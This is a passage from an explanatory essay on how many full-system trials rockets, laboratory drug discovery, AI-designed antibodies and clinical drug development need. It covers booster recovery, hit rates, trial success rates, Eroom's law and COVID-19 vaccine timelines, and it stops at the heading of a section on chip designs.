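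Chinese builders have also quickly learned to recover boosters. The private company LandSpace first flew its Zhuque-3 in December 2025. The rocket reached orbit, but its first stage crashed because an engine failed to restart properly about 3 kilometers above the ground, according to Business Standard's *China's LandSpace makes history, recovers rocket booster after launch*. The second Zhuque-3 reached orbit on 19 August 2026, and its first stage landed on legs in Gansu province.

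A net at sea had already caught the first stage of a state-built rocket, the Long March 10B, on 10 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). Another state-built rocket, the Long March 12A, had failed to land its first stage in December 2025. Chinese rockets therefore had two recoveries by late August 2026, compared with more than 600 for SpaceX. The two Chinese recoveries show that newcomers can repeat the achievement in a few attempts, but not yet that they can do it routinely.

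### The Space Shuttle's first flight

The Space Shuttle is the boldest example of designing at length before the first flight. NASA put two astronauts, John Young and Robert Crippen, on its first launch, on 12 April 1981. The first Saturn V also flew as a complete rocket, but without a crew. The shuttle Columbia returned from orbit and landed on a runway two days later, so the design met its main goal on the first full-system trial.

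NASA had tested much of the system beforehand. In 1977 pilots glided a Shuttle without engines down from the back of a large jet five times. Engineers fired the main engines on stands for more than 100,000 seconds in total. But the complete Shuttle had never launched or returned from orbit, and some predictions were wrong. At launch, a pressure wave from the solid boosters was several times stronger than expected. To stay balanced during re-entry, the Shuttle had to lower a control flap about twice as far as engineers had calculated. The flap could move that far, so the error did not cause an accident.

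Hamlin later estimated the chance of losing an early Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 12, so the first flight with astronauts succeeded partly through luck. Over the next 30 years Shuttles returned from orbit 133 times, according to Smith, but two were lost with their crews. NASA refurbished and reused the orbiters and solid boosters but threw away the large fuel tank on every flight. SpaceX plans to go further with Starship by reusing both complete stages.

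### Which method was quicker and cheaper

By number of launches, long design wins easily. By calendar time it does not.

| Rocket | Publicly announced | First launch | First booster recovery | Launches needed for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | 2005 | June 2010 | December 2015 | 20 |
| Starship | 2016 | April 2023 | October 2024 | 5 |
| New Glenn | 2016 | January 2025 | November 2025 | 2 |
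| Zhuque-3 | 2023 | December 2025 | August 2026 | 2 |

Starship and New Glenn are easy to compare because SpaceX and Blue Origin announced them in the same month, September 2016. New Glenn reached orbit 20 months before Starship, but Starship's booster returned 13 months before New Glenn's, even though Starship is larger and SpaceX replaced its original carbon-fiber design with steel. Starship could probably have reached orbit earlier if SpaceX had not held it just below orbital speed. Neither method was clearly faster, judging by these dates.

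Falcon 9 took about ten years from announcement to landing, slightly longer than New Glenn. But it began carrying cargo for customers years before it landed, and nobody had landed an orbital booster before. Zhuque-3 took less than three years. Its speed is better evidence for copying a proven idea than for frequent flying or long design.

Cost comparisons are less certain. NASA checked SpaceX's accounts and confirmed that it had spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9, after $90 million on Falcon 1. NASA's cost model had given an estimate of $1.7 billion to $4 billion for Falcon 9. The low cost can't all come from learning by flying, because SpaceX also had a small staff and made many parts itself. The $300 million also doesn't include work on reuse, which Musk said had cost the company at least $1 billion by 2017.

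SpaceX had spent more than $3 billion on Starship and its Texas site by May 2023, and Musk expected to spend about $2 billion in that year alone. Bezos put the cost of developing New Glenn at $2.5 billion in 2017, more than seven years before its first flight, and delays have probably raised it since. The Shuttle cost about $10 billion to develop in 1970s and early 1980s dollars, which is far more than either rocket after adjusting for inflation. These figures cover different work and different periods, so they can't show which method is cheaper for the same rocket.

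Careful preparation seems to have reduced the number of flights, but it saved little time overall, partly because preparing New Glenn also meant building factories and repeatedly testing engines on the ground. Faster design work alone would have shortened only part of this preparation. Falcon 9's landing trials used flights that customers had already paid for, an advantage few other projects can copy.

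## New drugs in the laboratory: how many molecules are made and tested

The full-system trial of a drug is giving it to patients. Before that, chemists and biologists run component tests on many molecules in the laboratory, and each test costs very little compared with a rocket launch. Researchers in one program may make thousands of molecules before they pick one to develop. Better design has reduced that number, most clearly for antibodies. Researchers once had to screen thousands to billions of candidate antibodies to find one that attached to its target, and now they can sometimes find one among 20. Laboratory time has also fallen, but by much less.

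### From target to candidate

Most programs begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity the drug should change. Researchers look for hits, which are molecules that show some effect on the target, and chemists then modify the best ones. *The new contraceptive revolution*, a review, describes the remaining work as repeated adjustment. Researchers measure how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a molecule, and whether it is toxic, and chemists then try to remove the faults. The molecule that the program picks for formal safety studies is the preclinical candidate.

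Chemists design a batch of compounds, make them, test them against the target and for other properties, and use the results to design the next batch. They call each round a design-make-test-analyze cycle. According to *Query Matters*, a paper on choosing which compounds to test, making a new compound takes about six chemical reactions on average. Large companies typically get results from their own test laboratories within a week. Even at one reaction a day, which is optimistic for difficult chemistry, making and testing a compound therefore takes almost two weeks, and in practice a round often takes a month or more. Chemists usually make many compounds in each round, so a program that makes 1,000 compounds may go through only a few dozen rounds.

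### From screening to design

Screening needs the least theory, because researchers test every compound in a large collection and keep whatever works. *Thinking Outside the Bug*, a review of antibiotic research, explains that drug companies enlarged their collections in the 1990s with combinatorial chemistry, in which chemists make hundreds of related compounds by attaching different pieces to a shared skeleton.

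If researchers know the target's three-dimensional shape, they can use a computer to try to fit virtual molecules into it, a method called docking, and then test only the molecules that seem to fit best. In 2002 researchers at the drug company Pharmacia and Northwestern University compared docking with physical screening on PTP1B, an enzyme linked to diabetes. They screened about 400,000 compounds and found 85 hits, or 0.02 percent. They then tested 365 compounds selected by docking from a different collection of about 235,000, and 127 of the 365 were hits, or 35 percent.

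Docking replaced hundreds of thousands of physical tests with a few hundred. But its strongest hit was only about two and a half times as potent as the strongest from screening, and both were much too weak to be drugs. Chemists would still have needed many rounds of improvement from either one.

The COVID Moonshot, an open project that began in 2020, looked for a drug against an enzyme that the coronavirus needs to multiply. *Open Science Discovery of Potent Non-Covalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors* reports that contributors proposed more than 18,000 designs and that the project made more than 2,400 of them. Researchers also determined more than 490 structures of the enzyme with a compound attached. The work produced a promising family of compounds, still one stage short of a candidate ready for human trials.

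Experienced chemists made the Moonshot's decisions, as is conventional, with help from software. One program worked out how to make each proposed compound from ingredients the supplier had in stock, and others estimated its potency. The team chose to move quickly instead of carefully comparing human and machine choices, so its results can't show how many compounds the software saved the team from making. The project also explored several chemical families, so it may have made more compounds than a company with a narrower aim would have.

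### Insilico's figures and the conventional baseline

Machine learning goes further than docking by using data on earlier compounds to propose new ones. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reports that its programs from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate, with 60 to 200 molecules made and tested in each. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* gives the average as about 70 molecules. Insilico had chosen 22 candidates by 2024 and 31 by 2026, when it still claimed an average of 12 to 18 months.

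These are company claims, and the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Insilico compares its 12 to 18 months with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional discovery. Some comparisons also set its 60 to 200 molecules against 5,000 to 10,000 for a conventional program. The drug industry has long used that larger range for the number of compounds that enter research for each approved drug, so it includes off-the-shelf molecules that companies screened and molecules from failed programs. Insilico's figure covers only molecules made for programs that reached a candidate.

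The Moonshot's 2,400 compounds are a better comparison because the project made them to order. Insilico used between a twelfth and a fortieth as many, but its average probably leaves out programs it abandoned. Some of its targets were also familiar. One program, for inflammatory bowel disease, reached a candidate in 12 months, but it targeted PHD, an enzyme that other companies' approved anemia drugs already block.

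Insilico may also be fast for reasons other than AI. Its chief executive told BioWorld in 2025 that the company does its early synthesis and testing in China, where contract laboratories are often quick and relatively cheap. A fair test would compare two teams with the same laboratories and target, only one of them using AI.

Even if the company's figures are right, time fell much less than the number of molecules. Time fell about 2.5-fold, from 2.5–4 years to 12–18 months, whereas the claimed fall in molecules is at least 25-fold from the inflated baseline and 12-fold from the Moonshot's. This difference is consistent with the AI mostly making each batch smaller and doing less to reduce the number of rounds.

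### Antibodies designed from scratch

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to recognize particular molecules, and many recent drugs are antibodies made for a chosen target. Researchers have usually found them by injecting the target into animals or by screening huge libraries of variants. In a common version of screening, each variant sits on the surface of a virus or a yeast cell. Researchers expose the whole library to the target, keep the variants that stick, and repeat. *JAM-2* (2025), a report by the AI antibody-design company Nabla Bio, says that the usual methods require screening billions of variants. This takes far less work than the number suggests, because a few test tubes can hold all the variants and each round of selection tests them in parallel.

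To design an antibody from scratch, researchers use a computer model to propose the part that touches the target, without starting from an antibody already known to bind to it. Until 2025, the hit rate, or the share of tested designs that bind to the target, rarely exceeded 0.1 percent, according to Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), so researchers still needed large screens to find the few that worked.

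The effect of a higher hit rate is easy to calculate. If each design binds with the same independent probability h, the chance of at least one hit among n designs is 1 − (1 − h)^n. For a 95 percent chance, the number of designs is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

| Hit rate | Designs needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 16% | about 17 |
| 39% | about 6 |

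Chai Discovery, an American company, reported in June 2025 that 109 of 701 antibody fragments designed with its model Chai-2 bound to their targets, a hit rate of 16 percent. The company tested up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets, and 26 of the targets had at least one design that bound. It had selected targets with no known antibody in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. The designs were either nanobodies, which are small single-chain antibody fragments, or fragments that join the binding regions of an antibody's two chains.

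Nabla Bio tested its own model, JAM-2, on 16 of the same targets later that year. For each target it made 45 nanobodies attached to part of an ordinary antibody, and 45 full-length antibodies. On average, 39 percent of the nanobodies and 18 percent of the full-length antibodies bound, and every target had at least one hit. Chai-2 had failed on some of these targets, but the comparison favors JAM-2 because Nabla Bio tested more designs per target, which makes at least one hit more likely.

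The companies also tested their designs differently. On one target, every nanobody from Chai-2 bound but none from JAM-2 did. Nabla Bio suspects that Chai-2's result was inflated because the test linked copies of the target together, which can make weak binding look stronger. Nabla Bio is a competitor, but the problem it describes is real. Academic results are just as hard to compare. Germinal, a model from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, had hit rates of 4 to 22 percent on four targets, with 43 to 101 designs tested for each. Researchers using RFantibody, from the University of Washington, screened about 9,000 designs for some targets. *Agent-guided de novo design of nanobody binders against a novel cancer target* reports hit rates of 0.1 to 39 percent for recent models, with the caveat that the rates come from different targets, screening methods and even definitions of a hit.

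Independent tests of the commercial models are scarcer. Chai Discovery says that the drug company GSK tested Chai's designs in its own laboratories and found binders to every target, but Chai doesn't give the hit rate or the number of targets. Chai also says that its newer model, Chai-3, succeeds on more targets than Chai-2, but its announcement gives no numbers. Aureka (2026) says that its AI-designed antibody surpassed the best experimental result in a blinded international competition, though this is the winner's own account.

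The better independent measurements are of miniproteins, which are smaller than antibodies and easier to design because their shapes are more rigid. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic's AI model Claude ran existing design software without human help on the designs. Two outside laboratories, which did not know how Claude had ranked the designs, found that 354 of 1,320 bound to their targets, or 27 percent. The laboratories' original results agreed for only 89 percent of the designs that both measured, so even a simple binding test leaves some doubt.

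| Model | Type of molecule | Designs per target | Hit rate | Targets with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 | Antibody fragments | up to 20 | 16% | 26 of 52 |
| JAM-2 | Nanobodies with an antibody tail | 45 | 39% | 16 of 16, both types together |
| JAM-2 | Full-length antibodies | 45 | 18% | 16 of 16, both types together |
| Chai-2 | Miniproteins | 20–25 | 68% | 5 of 5 |
| Claude with existing design software | Miniproteins | 30–150, usually 90 | 27% | 14 of 15 |

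Companies are also trying general-purpose language models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding to five targets.

### Why some targets still need more designs

Chai-2's results show that some targets are harder than others, which the formula does not account for. If all targets were equally difficult, an average of about 13 designs per target and a hit rate of 16 percent should have produced a hit for roughly nine in ten targets, but only half had one. For the harder targets, the 17 designs suggested by the average hit rate may be far too few.

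Shanehsazzadeh found the same pattern with miniproteins. Of the 90 designs for each target, 72 bound to the protein TREM2 and none bound to the protein MBP, though the true hit rate for MBP could still be as high as about 3 percent. The software's confidence scores were only slightly lower for the worst targets than for some of the successful ones, so they were little help in predicting which targets would fail. They were more useful for ranking designs for the same target. Almost half of the designs that ranked first bound to their target, compared with 28 percent of all the designs in the same rankings.

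Researchers may return to larger screens when a target is difficult. Nabla Bio tried JAM-2 on two receptors embedded in the cell's outer membrane, a type of target on which traditional methods often fail. The company made about 730 designs for each receptor. Of the designs for one receptor, 11.7 percent bound, compared with 3.8 percent for the other. At the lower rate, testing about 77 designs would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. The company also tested 12,000 designs for each of ten other targets to learn which parts of their surfaces antibodies could reach.

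Repeated rounds of laboratory testing can also improve the designs. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI systems that designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that fold up and bind to a target. Against the protein myoglobin, 10 percent of the designs in the first round appeared to bind. The rate fell to 4 percent in the second round, when an extra test weeded out aptamers that were sticking to the test material instead of the protein, and rose to 34 percent in the third. Prediction tools that had no data from these rounds were worse at picking the binders, so the experiments evidently supplied some of the information the AI systems needed.

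The high hit rates in the first round also depend on earlier experiments. The antibody models were trained largely on the Protein Data Bank, which holds more than 200,000 structures that laboratories have determined since the 1970s. Counting only new trials therefore leaves out many earlier ones, as it does for the Delta rocket and its predecessor Thor. Unlike the results of the Thor trials, the archive can be reused by anyone for a new target at almost no cost.

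Faster computing would now save little time, because Chai Discovery takes about a day to design antibodies and two weeks to make and test them. Better models save time mainly by letting researchers skip screening large numbers of antibodies and sometimes skip later rounds of improvement.

### What a binding hit leaves open

A hit shows that a molecule attaches to its target in a laboratory test, but Chai Discovery had not confirmed that its antibodies attached at the intended place. It had tested fragments, which may behave differently as part of a full antibody. It had estimated only by computer whether the immune system might attack the antibodies, and had yet to measure whether they survive heat, clump together or make a solution too thick to inject.

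Nabla Bio tested more of these properties. More than half of the designs it examined met its four main criteria, which cover how well cells produce the antibody, whether it stays as single molecules, how strongly it repels water and whether it sticks to things other than the target. An antibody can meet all four and still do nothing useful, for example because it attaches to a receptor without blocking it.

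Each further requirement increases the number of designs a program needs to test. Suppose that 16 percent of designs bind, half of those are practical to manufacture, and a fifth of the practical ones block the target. Only 1.6 percent of designs would meet all three requirements, so a program would need to test about 186 designs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with about 17 for binding alone. The 186 designs are still far fewer than 3,000, but the laboratory tests would not show whether blocking the target helps a patient.

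## New drugs in patients: why most candidates still fail

More than nine in ten drugs that companies start testing in people never reach the market, partly because laboratory tests poorly predict whether patients will get better. Better knowledge of human biology seems to raise the success rate. Drugs designed with AI have done well in the first stage of human testing, but there is much less evidence from the later stages.

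### The three phases

Companies usually test a drug in three phases before they ask a regulator to approve it. The trial sizes in the table come from the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website on AI-discovered drugs. The trial lengths come from Wong, Siah and Lo (2018). Their paper, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analyzed trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015.

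| Phase | People | What it tests | Median length of one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | 1.6 years |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and its side effects | 2.9 years |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than the alternative, and is safe in a larger group | 3.8 years |

The phases are mostly sequential, because a company uses the results of one to decide whether and how to run the next. A phase often includes more than one trial. Wong and colleagues found averages of 1.7 trials in phase 1, 2.0 in phase 2 and 2.8 in phase 3, so a drug that gets through all three phases has typically been in six or seven trials.

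A drug company can rarely fix a failed molecule the way engineers can fix a rocket after a failed flight. It can change the dose or choose different patients, but if the molecule is toxic or its target turns out not to affect the disease, the company has to start again with another candidate. The number of trials behind a successful drug therefore depends mostly on how many other candidates fail.

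### The chance of approval

The best-known success rates come from the *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report* by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American industry association. The last column applies them to 1,000 drugs entering Phase I.

| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 87 |
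| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 79 |

The overall chance is the product of the four rates:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079

A drug that enters Phase I has a 7.9 percent chance of approval, so companies need about 13 candidates in Phase I for each drug approved. The largest share drop out in Phase II because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug works. Even if every drug passed Phase I, the overall chance of approval would rise only to 15 percent. Some of the drugs that drop out might have worked, because companies also stop programs for lack of money or a change of strategy.

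Wong and colleagues arrived at 13.8 percent, mainly because they treated gaps in the data differently. Suppose that 100 drugs enter Phase II and 40 go on to Phase III, but the database has no Phase II record for 20 of those 40. Counting only recorded steps gives 20 successes out of 80, or 25 percent. Wong and colleagues assume that a drug in Phase III must have passed Phase II, which gives the correct 40 percent. When they counted only recorded steps, as BIO does, they got 6.9 percent from the same data. But their correction adds back missing successes and not missing failures, so it could make the rate look too high.

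The rate also depends on what counts as a program. Both figures count each combination of drug and disease as a separate program. Counting only the main disease for each drug raises Wong and colleagues' rate to 21.6 percent. The type of disease matters even more, with 3.4 percent of cancer programs succeeding compared with 33.4 percent of vaccine programs for infectious diseases.

Newer figures don't show an improvement. The rate fell to 6.7 percent for 2014 to 2023, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* The research company IQVIA uses a different measure, based on the phases that drugs completed in a single year. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* puts that measure at 10.8 percent in 2023, its highest level since 2018. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026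 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before.

### Eroom's law

Laboratory tools improved enormously while new drugs became more expensive. The number of molecules a chemist could make in a year grew about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s alone. Yet *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the research cost of each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Jack Scannell and three colleagues had named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years, which compounds to a roughly 100-fold fall over 60 years.

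Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that companies tested more molecules, but with models that poorly predicted results in patients. A model here is anything that stands in for a patient, such as a protein in a test tube or a mouse with an artificial version of the disease. Its predictive validity can be expressed as the correlation, r, between molecules' scores in the model and their benefits in people.

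A simplified calculation shows why r matters so much. Suppose that both the scores and the benefits follow a bell curve, and researchers pick the molecule with the best score out of n. The expected benefit of their choice, in standard deviations above the average molecule, is:

expected benefit = r × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected score of the best of n molecules. It grows slowly, from 3.24 for 1,000 molecules to 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000.

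| Molecules tested | Correlation with results in people | Expected benefit of the best-scoring molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.27 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many molecules, and raising it to 0.7 helps more than testing 100 times as many. Scannell and Bosley's more detailed calculations similarly showed that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even 100-fold change in the number of molecules.

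They also suggest a reason the models in use may have become worse. A good model leads to good drugs, and companies then have less reason to keep working on that disease. The diseases that remain, such as Alzheimer's, tend to be those with poor models. This is a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the predictive validity of most models over time.

Some evidence suggests that animal models are weak predictors of results in people. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a review, cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomized trials in people. For stroke, it reports no evidence that results in animals carried over to patients, despite massive investment. The one-third figure is only a rough guide, since researchers may skip a human trial because they lack money, even when the animal results are promising.

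### Rival explanations for the rising cost

Scannell's 2012 paper proposed other causes of the trend. New drugs have to compete with effective older ones that are now cheap, regulators demand more evidence than they did in 1950, and companies spent freely when profits were high. Researchers may also have found the easiest drugs first, although the paper gave this less weight.

Failure in trials can account for only a small part of a 100-fold rise in cost. If the chance of approval had fallen from 20 percent to 7.9 percent, companies would need about 13 candidates per approval instead of five, which would multiply the cost by about 2.5. Spending on each candidate would have to have risen about 40-fold to account for the rest. Larger trials are an obvious reason for such a rise, and they fit the explanations based on regulators and on competition from older drugs. If a new drug's advantage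 over the existing treatment is half as large, a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it.

Poor predictive validity is therefore a better explanation for why improved laboratory tools didn't lower the failure rate than for the whole rise in cost. It also fits a later finding by Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, who reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that the decline in R&D productivity had stopped around 2010. They partly attributed this to better information about which targets matter in people. Other things changed at the same time, including a shift toward rare diseases, so the timing alone doesn't show that better information was responsible.

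### What human genetics adds

Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a particular protein less active. If they are also less likely to get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent or treat that disease. In the standard example, people with weakened versions of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and companies later developed drugs that block the protein it encodes. Such evidence comes from people rather than animals, so it should better predict whether a drug will work in patients.

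In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The method starts with a list of pairs, each made up of a drug target and a disease that someone has tried to treat through it. Researchers note whether genetic studies link the target's gene to the disease and whether any drug for that pair was approved. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* applies the same approach to 37,377 pairs, of which 4,564 (12 percent) led to an approved drug.

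Relative success is the approval rate of pairs with genetic support divided by the rate of pairs without it. In a made-up example, 260 of 1,000 supported pairs and 1,000 of 10,000 unsupported pairs lead to approval. The rates are 26 and 10 percent, so the relative success is 2.6, even though 74 percent of the supported pairs fail.

This comparison is observational, because nobody assigned genetic support to targets at random. Scientists may have looked harder for genetic links to a target after a drug for it succeeded. Genetic support may also be more common for diseases that are easier to treat for other reasons. The review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the earlier studies did not select programs that had started from genetic evidence, so it is unclear how much a company would gain by using such evidence to choose targets.

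King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested some of these objections. They adjusted for properties of the targets and diseases, and checked whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. Where the responsible gene was clear, genetic support still more than doubled the approval rate. For diseases caused by a single gene, the link also held for later successes. Minikel and colleagues also found that the advantage grows with confidence in which gene is responsible. One would expect that pattern if the biology matters, although some of it could arise because some genes are better studied.

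*Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* similarly finds that the odds of having genetic support were 27 percent lower for trials that companies stopped early than for other trials.

Choosing the right patients may also help. Wong and colleagues found that programs succeeded 10.3 percent of the time when they used a biological marker to select patients, compared with 5.5 percent when they didn't. In cancer, the rates were 10.7 and 1.6 percent. The advantage disappeared when the researchers included trials that were still evaluating new markers, so it may depend on already knowing which marker to use.

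### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Researchers can use AI to choose the target, design the molecule, or find a new use for an old drug. There is no agreed rule about how much of this makes a drug "AI-discovered."

Jayatunga and colleagues published the broadest early count in 2024, and it included all three uses. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes their results for 75 drugs that companies specializing in AI had brought to trials since 2015. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded (about 87 percent), and in Phase II, 4 of 10 did (40 percent).

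The Phase I success rate is well above BIO's 52 percent, even allowing for the small sample. In Phase II, four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. How good that result looks also depends on the comparison. Some reviews describe 40 percent as normal, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an industry average of 29 percent.

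The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the difference between the phases by what they test. Phase I depends mainly on properties of the molecule, such as how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic, and AI seems to help design molecules that behave well. Phase II also depends on whether the target matters in the disease, so a good molecule aimed at the wrong target will still fail.

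The Phase I advantage may come partly from the choice of targets. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programs work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would need conventional drugs aimed at equally familiar targets.

Newer figures are similar. Roland reports that AI-enabled programs at small companies passed Phase I 75 percent of the time over the latest three years, much more often than comparable programs without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II. The sample is small, and most of the programs used AI to design molecules, typically for known targets. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives AI companies a Phase II success rate of 45 percent, compared with 29 percent for the industry, also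 from limited data.

If these gains last, companies would need fewer candidates for each approval. With BIO's rates for the other stages, a Phase I rate of 75 percent would raise the overall chance of approval from 7.9 to 11.4 percent, or one approval for about nine candidates instead of 13. If the Phase II rate also rose to 45 percent, the chance would be 17.7 percent, or about one in six. Both calculations assume that the extra drugs that pass an early phase would do as well in later phases as the others, which nobody knows yet.

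### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and the first approval

Rentosertib is the stronger test of AI's ability to choose a target. To treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein TNIK as a target and to design rentosertib, which blocks it. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3. Each of the trial's four groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

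Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib to its first Phase III patient in September 2026. The trial is expected to enroll 320 people and treat each for 52 weeks, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. Nimbus discovered it with physics-based simulation and machine learning, and Takeda bought it in 2022. Two trials with a combined 1,801 patients compared it with a placebo and an older drug, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. Takeda reports that about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and that both trials met all their main goals. The FDA is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

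Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, the same target as Sotyktu, which was already approved. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35 percent of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. This suggests that computational design can produce a better molecule for a known target. It provides little evidence about whether AI can find new targets, and physics-based simulation may have contributed as much as machine learning.

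No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which relies on a consulting company's page for this. China had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug, by September. Its developers started with a library of 49 billion compounds and physically narrowed it to just over 100. An AI model then picked nine for testing, and six were highly active, according to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. Whether Mprosevir is the first approved AI-discovered drug depends on whether choosing nine compounds from about 100 counts as discovery. The developers say it took three and a half years from discovering the candidate to finishing the trials.

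Other AI programs have failed in patients. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review, reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy. It also reports that Exscientia stopped another program without running its own trial, after data from a competitor's trial suggested that drugs of that type didn't work well.

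### How long the COVID-19 vaccines took

Faster design can save little time when trials take up most of the development time, as the COVID-19 vaccines show. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence around 10 January 2020. Moderna, an American company, and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine within days. It used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make one of the virus's proteins.

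| Date in 2020 | Step for Moderna's vaccine | Days since the design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Design settled | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer injected in Phase I | 63 |
| 27 July | Phase III begins | 196 |
| 16 November | First Phase III results | 308 |
| 18 December | FDA authorizes emergency use | 340 |

Trials and review took 277 of the 340 days. Even an instant design would have brought authorization forward by only a few days. The design was quick partly because researchers had already studied related coronaviruses and found how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Scientists had also been working on mRNA for decades.

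The vaccine trials were unusually fast. Companies overlapped the phases, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. BIO warned that this speed was "not the norm," and put the average time from Phase I to approval at 10.5 years.

The vaccine's timetable depended partly on biology. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers waited two more weeks for the immune response before counting cases for the main result. They then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch COVID-19. By the final analysis, 196 of about 30,000 volunteers had fallen ill, 185 of them in the placebo group. With twice as many volunteers, the same number of cases would have appeared in about half the time, so this wait depended on recruitment as well as on how fast the virus spread.

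Rules also added time. The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose before it would authorize a vaccine. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within weeks, so the rule had a biological basis, but the FDA chose the exact length. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have produced evidence of protection sooner, but it would have raised ethical problems and revealed little about rare side effects.

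### How much of a trial could be shorter

Biology accounts for only part of the time most drug trials take. The rentosertib trial treats each patient for 52 weeks because it measures how much lung function people lose in a year. Its lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of Phase III to approval under favorable conditions, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The other two to three years go to recruiting patients at 47 Chinese centers, analyzing the results, and preparing and reviewing the application. For zasocitinib, the main measure of success took only 16 weeks, but the FDA's decision will come more than four years after Takeda agreed to buy the drug. Part of that time went to following patients for longer to check safety and whether the benefit lasted.

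Recruitment is the largest opportunity to shorten trials, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. Companies also lose time between trials while they analyze results, raise money and plan the next one. These gaps grew by three months in the institute's latest data. The whole process from the start of trials took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

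Faster recruitment and review could therefore save years without any change in biology. Measuring a year's loss of lung function would still take a year, unless researchers found an earlier measurement that reliably predicted it. Such a measurement would be another gain in predictive validity, but researchers would first need trials with long follow-up to show that it worked.

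## New chip designs: how often the first version works

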